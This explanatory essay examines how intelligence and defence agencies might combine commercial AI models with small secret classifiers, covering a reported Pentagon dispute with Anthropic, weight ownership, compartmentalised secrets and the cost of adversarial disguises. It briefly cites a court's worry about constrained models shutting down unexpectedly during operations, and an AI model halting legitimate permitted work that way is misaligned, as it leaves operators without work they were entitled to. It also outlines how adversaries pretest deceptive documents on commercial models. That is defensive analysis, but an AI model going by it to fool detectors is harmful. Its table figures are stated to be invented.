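Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude to spy on Americans en masse or to wage lethal warfare autonomously. The Pentagon wanted the terms changed in 2026 to allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply chain risk on March 3, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

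Courts have since disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in September by two votes to one. The majority cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic argued that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It has asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

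Pentagon offices that relied on Claude had about six months to replace it. A government that owned its model would not have faced this problem. But the Pentagon signed up other suppliers in less than two months, and *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that their models would replace Claude on classified networks. An official told Vincent that the department would keep building systems that avoid "AI vendor lock". Designing software so that one commercial model can replace another is much cheaper than training a new model.

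An agency that wants more independence than this can hold its own copy of the weights, under a licence the supplier can't revoke. It could use an open-weight model, for example, or pay a vendor for a permanent copy. Neither requires training from scratch, though the adversary can start from the same open-weight model.

Bespoke models create their own dependence on the contractors that build them. NGA awarded the Sequoia contract to a single company, Enabled Intelligence, which was then five years old, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). If a small contractor trains a secret classifier and later goes out of business, the agency may own a model that nobody knows how to update.

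### Clearances and allies

Training a general model on secrets can undermine an agency's internal security. Intelligence agencies compartmentalise information so that each analyst sees only what the job requires. A language model trained on every compartment may reveal one analyst's secrets to another. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI company, gave German the example of an analyst working on Iraq who could ask such a model for the real names of agents in Asia.

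An agency could train a separate model for each compartment, but it would have to pay to train and test each one, and each would have less training data. A launcher classifier poses much less of a problem because it can only output labels.

The usual alternative is retrieval. The agency keeps its secret documents in a separate library, and the software gives a commercial model only the ones the analyst may read. The model uses them to write an answer and does not retain them. This protects secrets from analysts without the right clearance, but it does little to stop deception, because an adversary can test a misleading document on the same commercial model before planting it where the agency will collect it.

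Secrecy also makes it harder to work with allies. In Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (2026), NGA's director says commercial imagery helps strengthen partnerships because it is unclassified and easy to share. The agency also shares detections and models with partners, and it plans to supply image-recognition models for autonomous military systems, which an enemy might capture.

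Every additional copy of the weights increases the risk of a leak. If each organisation that holds them has an independent 3% chance of a leak in a given year, ten holders together have a 26% chance of at least one (1 − 0.97¹⁰). An agency can avoid most of this risk by sharing the model's detections but not its weights. Its allies then have to trust a model they can't test, and they can't use it when they lose their connection to the agency.

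### Combining a commercial model with a small secret one

An agency could use a commercial model for most of its work and add a small secret classifier that detects only launchers. An analyst would examine any image in which either model detects a launcher.

The secret classifier has to process the images that the commercial model rejected. If it only checks the commercial model's detections, it can reduce false alarms, but it will never detect a launcher that the commercial model missed.

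Suppose again that a disguise deceives the commercial model 60% of the time and the secret one 30% of the time. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the disguise deceives both 18% of the time. If every disguise that deceives the secret model also deceives the commercial one, the figure is 30%. Suppose also that the secret model raises a false alarm on 0.5% of ordinary images. With a million images and 100 attempted deceptions a year, the options are:

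| Arrangement | Successful deceptions | Cost on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model alone | 60 | None |
| Bespoke model alone | 30 | 20,000 extra errors |
| Both models on every image | 18 to 30 | 5,000 extra false alarms |
| Secret model added only at priority sites | 39 to 45 | 250 extra false alarms |

The last row assumes that priority sites account for 5% of the images and half of the attempted deceptions. As before, the figures are invented.

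Running both models on everything is at least as good against deception as running the bespoke model alone, and it loses much less accuracy. The agency keeps every correct detection that the commercial model makes, and the secret model can only add to them. If each false alarm takes an analyst five minutes to dismiss, 5,000 of them take about 417 hours, or roughly a quarter of an analyst's working year. But if the secret model's false-alarm rate were 5%, the agency would need two or three more analysts, and restricting that model to priority sites would look better.

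Combining models helps only if they make different mistakes, so a secret classifier trained on radar images of the same sites would be a better addition than one fine-tuned from a public photographic model.

The agency can also harden the secret model more strongly than it would harden its only model, because the commercial model will catch most of the undisguised launchers that the hardened one misses. If the secret model's weights leak, the agency is no worse at finding launchers than it was with the commercial model alone, unless analysts have started to treat a site as proven empty when neither model detects a launcher there.

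Captured documents are harder to handle this way, because a second model can't check a summary as easily as a label. But a small secret classifier could flag every document that appears to mention launchers, and analysts could read the original whenever the commercial model's summary omits them.
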